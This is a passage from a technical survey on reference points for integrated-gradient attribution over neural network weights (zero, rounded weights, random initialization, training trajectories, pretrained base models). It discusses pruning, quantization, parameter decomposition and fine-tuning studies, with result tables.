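Zero has a practical meaning when engineers plan to delete weights, because deleting a weight sets it to zero. If the slope of F stays constant as the weight goes to zero, deleting it lowers F by exactly the weight times its gradient. Tanaka and colleagues trace this score back to Skeletonization, a 1989 pruning method.

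In *SInGE*, Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues (2022) objected that the gradient often changes as weights shrink. They gradually shrank individual neurons in ResNet-56, an image network trained on CIFAR-10. For several neurons, the gradient was small at first but grew sharply as the weights approached zero. A score based on the first gradient would have marked these neurons as safe to delete.

SInGE therefore scores each neuron by shrinking its weights toward zero. On CIFAR-10, it repeatedly multiplies the neuron's weights by 0.95 while the rest of the network keeps its current weights. At each step it multiplies the norm (overall size) of the shrunken weights by the norm of their gradient, then adds up these products. It deletes the neuron with the lowest sum, recomputes the scores of the others and repeats, with some fine-tuning in between. Each layer has its own pruning target, so SInGE never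 has to compare scores across layers.

This procedure does not satisfy completeness, because taking norms discards the signs of the gradients. Even with signed gradients, the scores would not be shares of a single total. Each would measure the effect of removing one neuron from an otherwise intact network, and these effects need not add up to the effect of removing all the neurons together.

Yvinec and colleagues compared the criteria on ResNet-56, which had an accuracy of 93.46% before pruning:

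| Score used to choose neurons | 75% of parameters removed | 85% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 42.35% | 19.13% | 10.00% |
| Size of the gradient | 77.68% | 28.31% | 10.00% |
| Weight size times gradient size | 92.36% | 90.28% | 10.00% |
| Sum of gradient sizes along the path | 93.01% | 91.90% | 77.20% |
| Sum of weight size times gradient size along the path | 93.23% | 92.80% | 85.38% |

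At 75% pruning, integrating along the path improves accuracy by less than a percentage point over weight times gradient. At 90%, accuracy falls to chance for ten classes with weight times gradient but stays at 85.38% with the full SInGE score. It is unclear how much retraining contributed to this result, because Yvinec and colleagues label the comparison as free of fine-tuning but elsewhere list the same 85.38% for pruning with 1,000 steps of fine-tuning in between.

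Pruning methods for language models have mostly used less computation than integrated gradients requires. According to *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), retraining a large language model after pruning takes too much computation, so researchers have turned to methods that need only a small set of sample texts. One of these, Wanda, multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the signals that reach it. *Wanda++* (2025) adds a gradient computed within one block of the model, and *AutoAssumption* (2026) multiplies the squared weight by a rescaled gradient. Both compute their gradients at the unpruned weights rather than along a path. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) uses integrated gradients to choose neurons, but in its formula the path runs between two inputs while the weights stay fixed.

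Deleting weights can also help researchers study a behaviour. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a search for weights whose removal would suppress a target behaviour (sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user). Each weight's score estimates how much setting it to zero would raise the loss on responses that show the behaviour. The procedure protects weights that matter for other behaviours, sets the highest-scoring remaining weights to zero all at once and measures the effect. A zero reference suits this search because the score estimates the effect of setting a weight to zero, which is the change the experiment makes. The estimates for single weights may not add up to the effect of removing many together, but the experiment measures that joint effect.

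### Rounded weights as the endpoint

Quantization rounds weights to nearby values, so zero would be the wrong reference. Hu and colleagues integrate gradients along a path from the original weights to the rounded ones, and the scores add up to the rise in loss that rounding causes.

One-point scores estimate a change in loss using only derivatives at the original weights. In one test, rounding the weights of Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with 16 layers, to four bits raised its loss by 0.100. The gradient at the original weights predicted a rise of only 0.0009, and including second derivatives lowered the prediction slightly. When the layers were rounded one at a time, this estimate wrongly predicted a fall in loss for eight of them. The gradient alone was accurate to within 7% for a move one thousandth of the way to the rounded weights, but too low by a factor of 11 for a move one tenth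 of the way. Moving a weight to zero usually changes it much more than rounding does, so there is at least as much reason to distrust one-point scores for deleting many weights at once in a language model.

The increases in loss from rounding each layer separately add up to 0.093, while rounding all layers together increases the loss by 0.100. The difference comes from interactions between layers. The integral predicted the 0.100 increase almost exactly because the path to the fully rounded model includes these interactions.

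For ranking, however, Hu and colleagues use absolute values of the gradients. They describe the resulting total as an approximate upper bound on the change in loss, but the bound is very loose. The average scores they list for a selection of layers are all above 0.00000002 per weight, which would total more than 20 over a billion weights, although the loss rose by only 0.1. The accurate prediction must therefore come from the signed scores.

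Another limitation is that computing the scores requires the rounded weights. Hu and colleagues make a draft of the rounded weights with an older method, score it, and return the most important weights to full precision. In a two-bit version of the same model, this lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.67 to 16.01 and raised storage from 2.02 to 2.26 bits per weight.

If an engineer prunes half the weights, the appropriate endpoint is the model they will run, with those weights set to zero and the rest at their trained values, rather than the all-zero network. A path from the trained model to the pruned one gives every kept weight a score of zero and divides the actual damage from pruning among the deleted weights. As with rounding, this requires a draft list of weights to delete.

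### Removing components instead of single weights

A single weight may be the wrong thing to delete, because a network can spread one computation over many weights and use each weight in several computations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore split the whole list of weights into a sum of components:

$$\theta = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C.$$

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, is designed to split the trained weights into a sum of simple components, only a few of which are needed for any one input. Each component P is as long as θ and can have non-zero entries in any layer. Ablating a component means removing it from the sum. Removing every component leaves the zero vector, which Braun and colleagues describe as a "null mechanism".

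To find the components that matter for an input, they multiply each entry of a component by the gradient of the output at the trained weights and add up the products. With several outputs, they take the root mean square. If a component consists of a single weight, this is the absolute value of weight times gradient. The integrated version would use average gradients along the line from zero to θ:

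$$\mathrm{IG}_{P} = \sum_i P_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Because the components add up to θ, these scores add up to F(θ) − F(0), so completeness still holds for components as it does for weights. Braun and colleagues mention integrated gradients as a possible improvement on the plain gradient, which becomes unreliable when, for example, a softmax saturates, but they did not test it.

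They also explain why removing all the supposedly unused components at once is too weak a test. Someone could take a set of specialist networks unrelated to the trained one and add a final component so that they all sum to θ. One specialist would be enough to reproduce the output on each task, but none would describe how the trained network works. Braun and colleagues therefore require the output to stay the same when any combination of unused components is removed, fully or partly. Under this condition, two components that cancel each other cannot both count as unused.

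The method recovered the mechanisms of small test networks well when those mechanisms were already known. In a network that stored 40 features in 10 dimensions, the components pointed almost exactly in the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996 (1 is perfect), but were about 6% too small. The method required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings for real models.

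Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) abandoned gradient scores in its successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, arguing that they often approximate the effects of ablation poorly. Their method trains small networks to predict how far each component can shrink on a given input without affecting the output. It then shrinks the components by random amounts within those limits and checks whether the output stays the same. Zero is still each component's lower limit, but the method tests partial removals directly instead of averaging slopes as integrated gradients would.

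Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this approach to a language model with 67 million parameters. They divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these remained in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each position in a text. When they shrank the other pieces by random amounts, the loss rose from the original model's 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after 27% of its training compute. They also used an optimizer to search for the most damaging permitted combination of removals, measuring damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. The divergence reached 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160, so some pieces that the method classed as unimportant must matter in certain combinations.

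### When to use zero

Zero is the right reference when the change under study sets weights to zero, as deleting weights or removing a component does. The path should then change only the weights being removed. Zero is also a reasonable reference for dividing a whole logit among the weights within one layer of a bias-free ReLU network, where a single gradient is enough to compute the attributions.

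Zero weights are a poor reference for finding where a model learned a particular behaviour, because they fail the condition that Xie and colleagues set. In a language model that refuses harmful requests, the scores would also include credit for recognising words and following grammar, and the weights specific to refusal might account for only a small part of the total. A contrast such as a logit difference removes some of this shared ability from F but cannot separate what the model learned early in training from what it learned late.

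The effect of setting all parameters to zero also depends on which numbers count as the parameters. Setting every weight of a LoRA-tuned model to zero destroys it, while setting only the entries of the two LoRA matrices to zero restores the base model. Zero has no special status in training either, because gradient descent normally starts from random weights. Braun and colleagues look for mechanisms in the weights because training puts them there, but components that add up to the trained weights also have to account for whatever remains of the initial random weights.

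## Random initialization as the reference

With random initial weights as the reference, integrated gradients divides the whole change in loss from training among the parameters. A ten-class classifier usually starts near chance, with a loss of about ln 10, or 2.3, so the scores add up to the change from there to the trained model's loss. A zero reference gives almost the same total but divides it differently, because weights that training never moved score zero only when the reference is their initial values. In a fine-tuned language model, the total covers pretraining as well as fine-tuning.

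"Random initialization" can mean the model's own starting weights, a fresh draw from the same distribution, or many draws over which a researcher averages the scores. The model's own starting weights require a saved checkpoint, or the random seed and the original code. A fresh draw is easier to get, but it adds noise. If θ⁰ is the model's own starting point and θ′ is a fresh draw, then

$$\theta_i - \theta'_i = (\theta_i - \theta^0_i) + (\theta^0_i - \theta'_i).$$

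When the reference is a new random initialization, the difference between a trained weight and its reference value is the sum of two terms. The first is the change made by training. The second is the difference between the weight's original initial value and its value in the new initialization, which has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of the initialization. The second term can be much larger than the first in very wide networks whose weights barely move during training, which Lucas, Bae and colleagues (2021) discuss in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes*.

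### Neurons in unrelated networks do not match

A fresh draw has a further problem, which is that its twelfth neuron has nothing to do with the trained model's twelfth neuron. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, express this with a permutation matrix P, which reorders a list:

$$W'_\ell = P\,W_\ell, \qquad b'_\ell = P\,b_\ell, \qquad W'_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1}P^{\top}.$$

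The first two equations reorder the neurons of layer ℓ, and the third reorders the next layer's input weights to match, so the network computes the same function. A three-layer network with 512 neurons per layer has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ such orderings, and the random seed determines which one training reaches.

Suppose a network has two neurons and F = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. Training moves (a₁, b₁) from (1, −1) to (3, 2) and leaves (a₂, b₂) at (2, 2). With the network's own initialization as the reference, the first neuron scores 7 in total and the second scores 0. If we swap the two neurons in the reference only, the reference still computes the same function and the total is still 7, but the first neuron scores 2 and the second scores 5, even though training did not change the second neuron.

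Ainsworth and colleagues searched for permutations that align two separately trained networks. Before alignment, blends of the two performed much worse than either network. Alignment eliminated the rise in loss between them for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and for wide networks on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, it reduced the rise by 67%.

Alignment helps little with a fresh initialization, because untrained neurons have no learned function to match. Ainsworth and colleagues could not find a good alignment early in training. They cite concurrent work that connected networks at initialization, but only by using a permutation computed after both had finished training. Even with such a permutation, the reference would be the starting point of a different network.

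In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c also leaves the output unchanged. If both endpoints are rescaled in the same way, each weight's change is multiplied by some factor and its gradient is divided by the same factor, so its score stays the same. For F = ab, the path from (1, −1) to (3, 2) gives scores of 1 and 6. Doubling a and halving b at both endpoints gives a path from (2, −0.5) to (6, 1) with the same scores. Rescaling only the trained model gives a path from (1, −1) to (6, 1), with scores of 0 and 7.

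Anyone who reorders or rescales a trained model's parameters therefore has to do the same to its saved initialization. A zero reference doesn't need this adjustment, because zeros stay zero when reordered or rescaled.

### Averaging over many draws

Averaging the scores over many fresh draws of the initialization removes the dependence on any single draw. Researchers have done the same for input baselines. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) defines Shapley scores averaged over a distribution of baselines, and *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes averaging integrated gradients over baselines of random noise. An objection in the second paper is that a noise image is as unlike the training images as a black one. This objection is weaker for weights, because training starts from random weights.

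However, the average also discards the information about where this particular model started. Initial weights are normally independent with a mean of zero. For F = ab, the average score of a is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a-a')\,\frac{b+b'}{2}\right] = \frac{ab}{2},$$

because every term that contains a′ or b′ averages to zero. This is exactly the score from a zero reference: 3 for each weight in the example, instead of 1 and 6.

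The same equality holds for any network without ReLUs or other nonlinear steps, because each product of weights in its output contains a given weight at most once. For these networks, the researcher does many times the computation to get the same scores a zero reference would give. ReLUs break the exact equality because the random draw affects which neurons are active along the path, but the scores still lack information about the model's own starting point.

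### The loss between initialization and the trained model

Several groups have measured how the blended models perform along this path. *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe, 2014) reports no significant obstacles in the loss along the straight line from initialization to solution in a variety of networks. Lucas and colleagues call a steady fall in loss along this line monotonic linear interpolation.

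They found that the loss falls steadily along the line for most architectures and settings, but often doesn't with large learning rates, batch normalization, or Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. Of the small digit and clothing classifiers that trained successfully with a learning rate of 1.0, 71% had a rise in loss somewhere on the line. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with Adam showed a rise 3.2 times as often as networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient on small random batches. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reported a steady fall in all 60 trials on networks that solve differential equations, even with initial weights five times the usual size.

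Even if the loss never rises along the line from the random initialization to the trained model, it can fall very unevenly. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, measured the test loss at 100 points along this line. For two CIFAR-10 networks, the loss stayed near its initial value for most of the way. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, he detected no fall before the trained model itself.

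Such a plateau makes the integral hard to compute. If the training loss behaves like Frankle's test loss, a sum with 100 equal steps takes 99 of its gradients from the plateau and the last from the trained model, where the gradient is usually small. The sum could therefore miss nearly the whole fall in loss. The completeness check would reveal the error, and placing more steps near the end should reduce it. The weights can also have an effect where the loss is flat, because positive and negative contributions can cancel.

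*Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains one cause of the plateau. If a network with r layers starts from small weights and has biases only in its last layer, its output at α is roughly αʳ times the trained network's signal plus α times the trained biases. With ten layers, the model at α = 1/2 has half of the biases but only about a thousandth of the signal, so it assigns every image to the class with the largest bias. In networks that Wang and colleagues trained without biases, the plateau in the error rate was much shorter or absent. When the initial weights are this small, the path from them is close to the path from zero, so the two references should give similar scores.

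A barrier, where the loss rises before it falls, distorts the scores in another way. If the loss climbs from 2.3 to 5 and then drops to 0, the scores still add up to −2.3, but they combine a rise of 2.7 with a fall of 5. Weights can get credit for lowering the loss from a peak that training never passed through. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, found barriers on an artificial dataset of spirals, although the loss fell smoothly on MNIST with the same architecture and optimizer.

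Neither a plateau nor a barrier implies that training went badly. Vlaar and Frankle varied the data, initialization, optimizer and architecture, and found that the shape of the loss along the line did not reliably indicate test accuracy. They also moved one block of a ResNet-18 at a time from its initial to its trained values, keeping the rest of the network at its trained values. The loss had a barrier for some blocks and fell steadily for others, while the path for the whole network had a plateau. A whole-network path can therefore be misleading about the effect of resetting a single block to its initial values.

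The loss curve also cannot show whether the reference is the model's own initialization. Lucas and colleagues drew lines from 15 random initializations to one trained network and found that the loss behaved the same way as it did from the network's own initialization. Vlaar and Frankle saw this on MNIST too, although on the spirals dataset the barriers were higher from unrelated initializations. A smooth curve from a new random initialization is therefore no evidence that the initialization's neurons match those of the trained model.

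A slightly later checkpoint may be a worse reference than random initialization. In Frankle's CIFAR-10 experiments, barriers appeared on the line to the final model when the line started from about step 16 of 62,560. They disappeared only for starting points after about step 8,000 in one network and step 2,000 in the other. Vlaar and Frankle found no barriers for networks that started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

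The stored batch normalization means and variances do not fit the blended models on this path, so Lucas and colleagues recomputed them with a full pass over the training data at each of their 50 points.

### Following the training trajectory instead

The straight line is not the route that training took. An attribution can follow the real trajectory instead, by multiplying each weight's movement at every step by its gradient at that step and adding up the products. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, define a weight's contribution as

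$$\omega_i = -\int_{t_0}^{t_1} \frac{\partial L(\theta(t))}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}\,dt .$$

The minus sign makes contributions positive when they lower the loss L. They add up to the total fall in loss, as straight-line scores would with their signs reversed. The two sets of scores differ only in how they divide that total among the parameters. We saw the same difference for F = ab, where the straight line gave 1 and 6 and moving a before b gave −2 and 9.

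Integrating along a trajectory can even assign credit to a weight that ends where it began. Suppose a network starts at (a, b) = (2, 2) and ends at (3, 2), but b falls to 0 before a moves and then returns to 2. The fall in b lowers F by 4, the change in a has no effect while b is 0, and the return of b raises F by 6, so a scores 0 and b scores 2. Along the straight line, a scores 2 and b scores 0. Restoring b to its initial value would change nothing, so the straight line is the better choice here for predicting the effect of restoring a weight.

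The training path and the straight line can also give the same contributions. Zenke and colleagues showed that, for slow gradient descent into a bowl-shaped (quadratic) loss, a weight's average contribution is proportional to the curvature of the loss in that weight if the starting displacements from the minimum are independent and equally variable. The straight line gives exactly the same average. For a single starting point, the two paths agree if the weights don't interact.

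Zenke and colleagues wanted to train one network on several tasks in turn without erasing what it had learned. Their method, Synaptic Intelligence, divides each weight's contribution to the fall in loss by the square of the distance the weight moved (plus a small constant), then penalizes changes to high-scoring weights during later tasks. The resulting scores no longer add up to that fall.

The method reduced forgetting, but this isn't good evidence that it attributes the fall in loss correctly. As Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, points out, it uses the same small batch of examples to update a weight and to measure its gradient. If the true gradient is g and the batch adds noise n, the product of update and gradient contains (g + n)², which on average exceeds the correct g² by the variance of the noise. Weights with noisy gradients therefore get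 too much credit. Benzing separated the two parts by using a second, independent batch:

| Importance score | Average accuracy, permuted MNIST | Average accuracy, split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| Original Synaptic Intelligence | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| Without the noise bias | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| Noise bias alone | 97.2% | 75.1% |

The bias alone worked as well as the original method, and removing it made the method worse. Benzing concludes that the scores work because they approximate the square root of the Fisher information, an average of squared gradients. *Affect and Effect* (2026) applies this analysis to recognising emotions from brain recordings and argues that noise makes the importance estimates unreliable for that task.

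Loss Change Allocation (*LCA*) measures the trajectory more accurately. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained networks on small batches but computed the gradients for LCA over the entire training set. Within each step, they combined the gradients at the start, midpoint and end with weights of 1, 4 and 1, adding more points until the error in that step's loss change was below 0.001. They studied four small image networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

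For ResNet-20 with SGD, using only the gradient at the start of each step overestimated the total fall in loss by about 1,190%, while the finer method, with its extra gradients, was off by 0.03%. Synaptic Intelligence has the error from using only the starting gradient, as well as the noise bias. The accurate method is limited to small and medium-sized networks because computing gradients over the full training set takes so much compute.

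Lan and colleagues found that in a typical training step, only 50% to 58% of the weights that affected the loss lowered it. For ResNet-20 trained with SGD, the figure was 50.7%, and a weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average. Trajectory scores can therefore be small totals left after many movements nearly cancel, whereas the straight line uses only each weight's net change.

Over the whole of training, the first and last layers of this network raised the loss on average, while every other layer lowered it. Freezing the last layer at its initial values reduced the final training loss, but freezing the first layer did not, because nearby layers then contributed less. Even an accurate trajectory score therefore does not predict the effect of never training a layer, since the other layers would have taken a different path.

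The division also depends on the optimizer. Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer's updates lagged behind changes elsewhere in the network, so they reduced that layer's momentum, which carries earlier updates into later ones. The last layer then lowered the loss instead of raising it, but neighbouring layers began to raise it.

F can be a loss other than the one used for training. Wiewel and Yang (2019), in *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on one task and then on another, and divided the rise in the first task's loss among the weights. The convolutional layers contributed less than the later, fully connected ones. When the second task added new digit classes to a shared output layer, the last layers contributed the most. The reference is the network at the end of the first task rather than a random one, because forgetting starts there.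 *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) likewise multiplies the gradient of one part of the loss by updates that also reflect other objectives.

### Initial values or zero for unneeded weights

It is unclear whether the neutral value of an unimportant weight is zero or its initial value. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, tested both in four small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained each network, pruned the weights with the smallest final values and reset the others to their initial values. They then retrained the network with the pruned weights frozen either at zero or at their initial values.

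Setting pruned weights to zero generally gave significantly better accuracy than setting them to their initial values, although initial values sometimes did better when very few weights remained. Zhou and colleagues suspected that zero worked because most of the pruned weights had been moving towards it during training. So they tried a mixed rule, which set a pruned weight to zero if training had moved it towards zero and to its initial value otherwise. This matched the all-zero rule at low pruning rates and beat it at high ones. The results support choosing a neutral value based on how the weight moved, but the experiment retrained the networks each time, so it does not test attribution scores directly.

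Zhou and colleagues also found that removing certain weights can raise an untrained network's accuracy well above chance. They kept the weights that were large after training and had not changed sign, returned them to their initial values and set the rest to zero. Without further training, such networks reached up to 80% accuracy on MNIST, where chance is about 10%.

Initialization is an awkward reference when a network is improved by deleting some of its randomly initialized weights and leaving the rest untrained. The kept weights still have their initial values, so they all score zero, and the deleted weights, the only ones that changed, receive all the credit for the improvement. With zero as the reference, the deleted weights score zero and the credit is shared among the kept weights, which are the ones the resulting network uses.

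### Averaging gradients around the trained model

Payne, Patrick and Fernandez avoid choosing a reference in *Explaining Model Parameters Using the Product Space*. They average each weight's gradient over a sample of inputs and over random points within a chosen radius of the trained weights. They call one of their scores "Integrated Gradients", but it does not integrate along a path or multiply by the weight's change, so it does not satisfy completeness. It estimates the average slope of F near the trained model, not each weight's share of the change in F from training.

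The scores can still produce a useful ranking. Payne and colleagues zeroed the highest-scoring weights in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, taking the same proportion from every layer except the last. Judged against random pruning, the averaged gradient identified important weights at all three radii they tested.

They then computed scores from images of a single CIFAR-10 class and used them to prune the network. In their most selective examples, the F1 score for that class, which combines false alarms and misses, fell to zero while the overall F1 score stayed at about 0.60. If the overall score is an average over the ten classes, the other nine averaged about 0.67, so the deleted weights probably contributed to recognizing some of those classes too.

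## The pretrained base model as the reference

With the pretrained base model as the reference, integrated gradients attributes the difference in behaviour between the base and fine-tuned models to specific weight changes. The sum of these attributions excludes whatever F gained during pretraining.

Fine-tuning starts from the base weights, so each neuron of the fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the base model but not in a fresh random initialization. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, checked this in one block of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, left the block's neuron weights pointing in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 1.000. When Wang shuffled the base block's neurons without changing the function it computes, the similarity fell to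 0.002.

Unchanged weights score zero with this reference, so it narrows the search considerably if developers froze some layers or trained LoRA updates for only a few matrices, but much less after full post-training. Wang compared Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version and found that all 291 weight matrices and vectors had changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, all but two of 339 had changed, and those two were small bias vectors. The changes were mostly small, averaging 0.6% of the size of the weights in Mistral 7B and 15.6% in Llama 3.2 1B, which had the largest average change of the eight models.

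Abilities that the two models share cancel from the total only if F is equal at both ends. Arora and colleagues report scores for Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the base model scored 67.6 and the tuned model 69.1, so knowledge nearly cancels. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, the base model scored 27.5 and the tuned model 74.7. If F depends on getting a well-formed answer to a request, the total therefore includes much of what the model learned about answering requests in general.

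Individual weights can have large scores even when the scores sum to zero. Suppose F = ab and fine-tuning moves (a, b) from (2, 3) to (3, 2). F is 6 at both ends, but a scores 2.5 and b scores −2.5. A ranking by absolute value would put both weights near the top, although their combined effect on F is zero.

### Why the gradient at one end is not enough

A cheaper score would multiply each weight's change by a single gradient, taken at the base model or at the fine-tuned one. Take a model with one weight and the loss

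$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2, \qquad \theta' = 0, \quad \theta = 1 .$$

Fine-tuning moves the weight from 0 to 1 and the loss falls from 1/2 to 0, so the true change is −1/2. The slope is θ − 1. At the base model it is −1, and the change times the gradient is −1, twice the true value. At the fine-tuned model the slope is 0, and so is the score. The integral gives the exact answer:

$$(1-0)\int_0^1 (\alpha - 1)\,d\alpha = -\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

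A sum with 50 steps gives −0.49.

The loss gradient is often small at the fine-tuned model, because training often continues until the loss has almost stopped falling. A score based on that gradient can rate the most useful changes as unimportant. A score based on the gradient at the base model overrates the changes here, because it is calculated as if the loss kept falling at its initial rate over the whole move.

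One gradient is enough when F is nearly linear between the two models. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, studied when this holds for a model's outputs. They added a penalty on the squared distance from the base weights and compared the fine-tuned model with a linear approximation that uses only the base model's outputs and gradients. For squared loss, they proved an upper limit on the gap between the two. The limit grows with training time and also depends on the base model's initial error and how quickly its gradients change nearby. They acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning isn't always close to linear and that too strong a penalty can make the fine-tuned model worse.

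However, the loss can be curved even when the outputs are linear. In the one-weight example, the output could be θ itself, with a desired output of 1. The output is then linear in θ, but the squared loss is still curved, so both one-gradient scores are still wrong. Nearly linear fine-tuning therefore justifies using a single gradient for a logit difference but not for a loss. For squared loss with linear outputs, the average of the gradients at the two ends is exact.

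A steady gradient direction does not justify using a single gradient either, because the gradient's size can still change. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) reports that the gradients from the first five epochs (passes through the training data) had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the gradient from the first. In the one-weight example, the gradient points the same way throughout, but its size shrinks from 1 to 0.

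For very short fine-tuning, a one-gradient score can even be redundant. According to *Model Merging* (2026), the fine-tuning difference after one epoch of gradient descent is exactly −η times the gradient at the base model, where η is the learning rate. Later epochs add an error of order η². If F is the training loss and gᵢ is its gradient for weight i, the score at the base model is

$$(-\eta g_i)\,g_i = -\eta g_i^2 = -\frac{(\theta_i-\theta'_i)^2}{\eta}.$$

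This ranks the weights only by how far they moved, the ranking Xie and colleagues rejected. The base gradient adds information in this case only if F is something other than the training loss.

### The loss between a base model and its fine-tuned version

The integral also uses gradients from blends of the two models, so it matters whether these blends still predict text well. Wang measured the loss of 11 blends on Wikipedia text for each of several language models. In four instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the loss fell steadily from the tuned model to the base model, by only 0.04 to 0.09 nats (the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms). The blends therefore predicted ordinary text about as well as the two trained models.

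Llama 3.2 1B was an exception, with loss climbing from 3.22 at the instruction-tuned end to 5.91 at the base end. That is implausibly high for a working base model, so the rise may not be a property of the true line between the two models. Wang describes blending the transformer blocks, and if the embeddings and final layers kept their instruction-tuned values, the last blend was a mixture of the two models instead of the base model. Replacing the last block alone raised the loss by 2.76, which fits this explanation. The reference needs to include every part of the base checkpoint, because otherwise F(θ′) is the score of a mixture.

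Wang also tested two models that had received much more training after the base stage, on code and on mathematics. Their loss rose by 6.7 and 7.8 nats along the line. The same doubt about the end point applies here. But the weights had also moved much further, by at least 30% of their size, so a pretrained checkpoint is not always a close reference.

These measurements cover general text, which both models handle well, not the behaviour that fine-tuning added. As the blend moves towards the fine-tuned model, accuracy on the new task usually rises steadily while accuracy on the original task falls, according to *Edit at your own risk* (2023). The paper suggests that exceptions are rare partly because fine-tuning usually keeps the weights close to their starting values.

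There are exceptions. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) examined the lines from CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text, to several fine-tuned versions of it. Some of these lines had a loss barrier, while on others a blend of the two models was more accurate than either model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) names a shared pretrained checkpoint as the most important condition for a low-loss line between two fine-tuned language models. That finding makes a smooth line from the checkpoint itself more likely but does not guarantee one.

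### Finding the filters that remove blur and noise

Xie and colleagues used this kind of reference in 2021 to study networks that enlarge photographs. Many such networks had one branch to identify the damage in a picture and another to repair it. Xie and colleagues found that a network with a single branch did about as well, and wanted to know whether it had developed separate parts for different kinds of damage.

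Their base model doubled the size of clean pictures, and they fine-tuned it for 100,000 steps on pictures with added blur, noise, both or neither. The base model keeps the blur when it enlarges a blurry picture, while the fine-tuned model removes it, so the difference in their squared errors on the same picture measures the new ability fairly directly.

To test the ranking, they restored the highest-scoring filters. They preferred this to deleting filters, which causes severe artifacts because the filters depend on one another. They then measured how much the output changed, using differences between neighbouring pixels so that an overall shift in brightness would not count. The results, in thousandths, are averages over three training runs:

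| Filters chosen by | Blurry input, 1% restored | Blurry input, 5% restored | Noisy input, 1% restored | Noisy input, 5% restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients over the weights | 6.68 | 7.53 | 6.62 | 16.28 |
| Gradients along an input path | 4.31 | 6.41 | 4.22 | 8.01 |
| Size of the weight change | 0.18 | 2.16 | 0.49 | 3.25 |
| Random choice | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

For blurry inputs, the top 1% of filters ranked by integrated gradients had 37 times the effect of the 1% that changed most during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning evidently changed many filters a lot without much effect on blur removal. Blur removal is also concentrated in fewer filters than noise removal. Going from the top 1% to the top 5% of filters adds little to the effect for blur but more than doubles it for noise.

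The table measures how much the output changed, not whether it got worse. Xie and colleagues address quality with example pictures, in which restoring 1% of the filters brings back either the blur or the noise while the network still removes the other.

This selectivity depends on subtracting the scores for other kinds of damage. Without the subtraction, restoring the top 1% for blur could also make the network lose its ability to remove noise. The base model was the same in both cases. Using it as the reference limited the search to what fine-tuning had changed, but fine-tuning had taught the network both abilities, and distinguishing them required a second set of inputs.

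A second experiment tested whether the positions of the filters matter as well as their final values. Xie and colleagues went back to the base model and retrained only 1% of its filters, at the positions each method had selected. They measured the results in PSNR, a measure in decibels (dB) of how close a picture is to the clean original, where higher is better:

| Filters retrained | Blurry input, using the filters for blur | Noisy input, using the filters for noise |
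|---|---|---|
| All | 29.20 | 26.71 |
| 1% by integrated gradients over the weights | 28.05 | 25.79 |
| 1% by gradients along an input path | 26.47 | 25.47 |
| 1% by size of the weight change | 26.76 | 25.45 |
| 1% at random | 27.03 | 25.53 |

The selected positions closed 47% of the gap between retraining random filters and retraining all of them for blur, and 23% for noise. The position of a filter seems to matter, at least for blur. The input-path method did fairly well in the restoring test but worse than random in this retraining test, and Xie and colleagues could only guess at the reason. A filter that matters in a finished network may not be a good place to start relearning the ability.

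They also used the rankings to identify the damage in a single picture by comparing its top filters with the lists for blur and noise. This method was right 96% of the time for blur and 98% for noise. However, the score as they define it requires the clean original, which someone with only a damaged photograph would not have.

The experiments used one strength of blur and one of noise, on two fairly simple kinds of network without attention layers. Xie and colleagues list both as limitations.

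### A reference trained to copy its input

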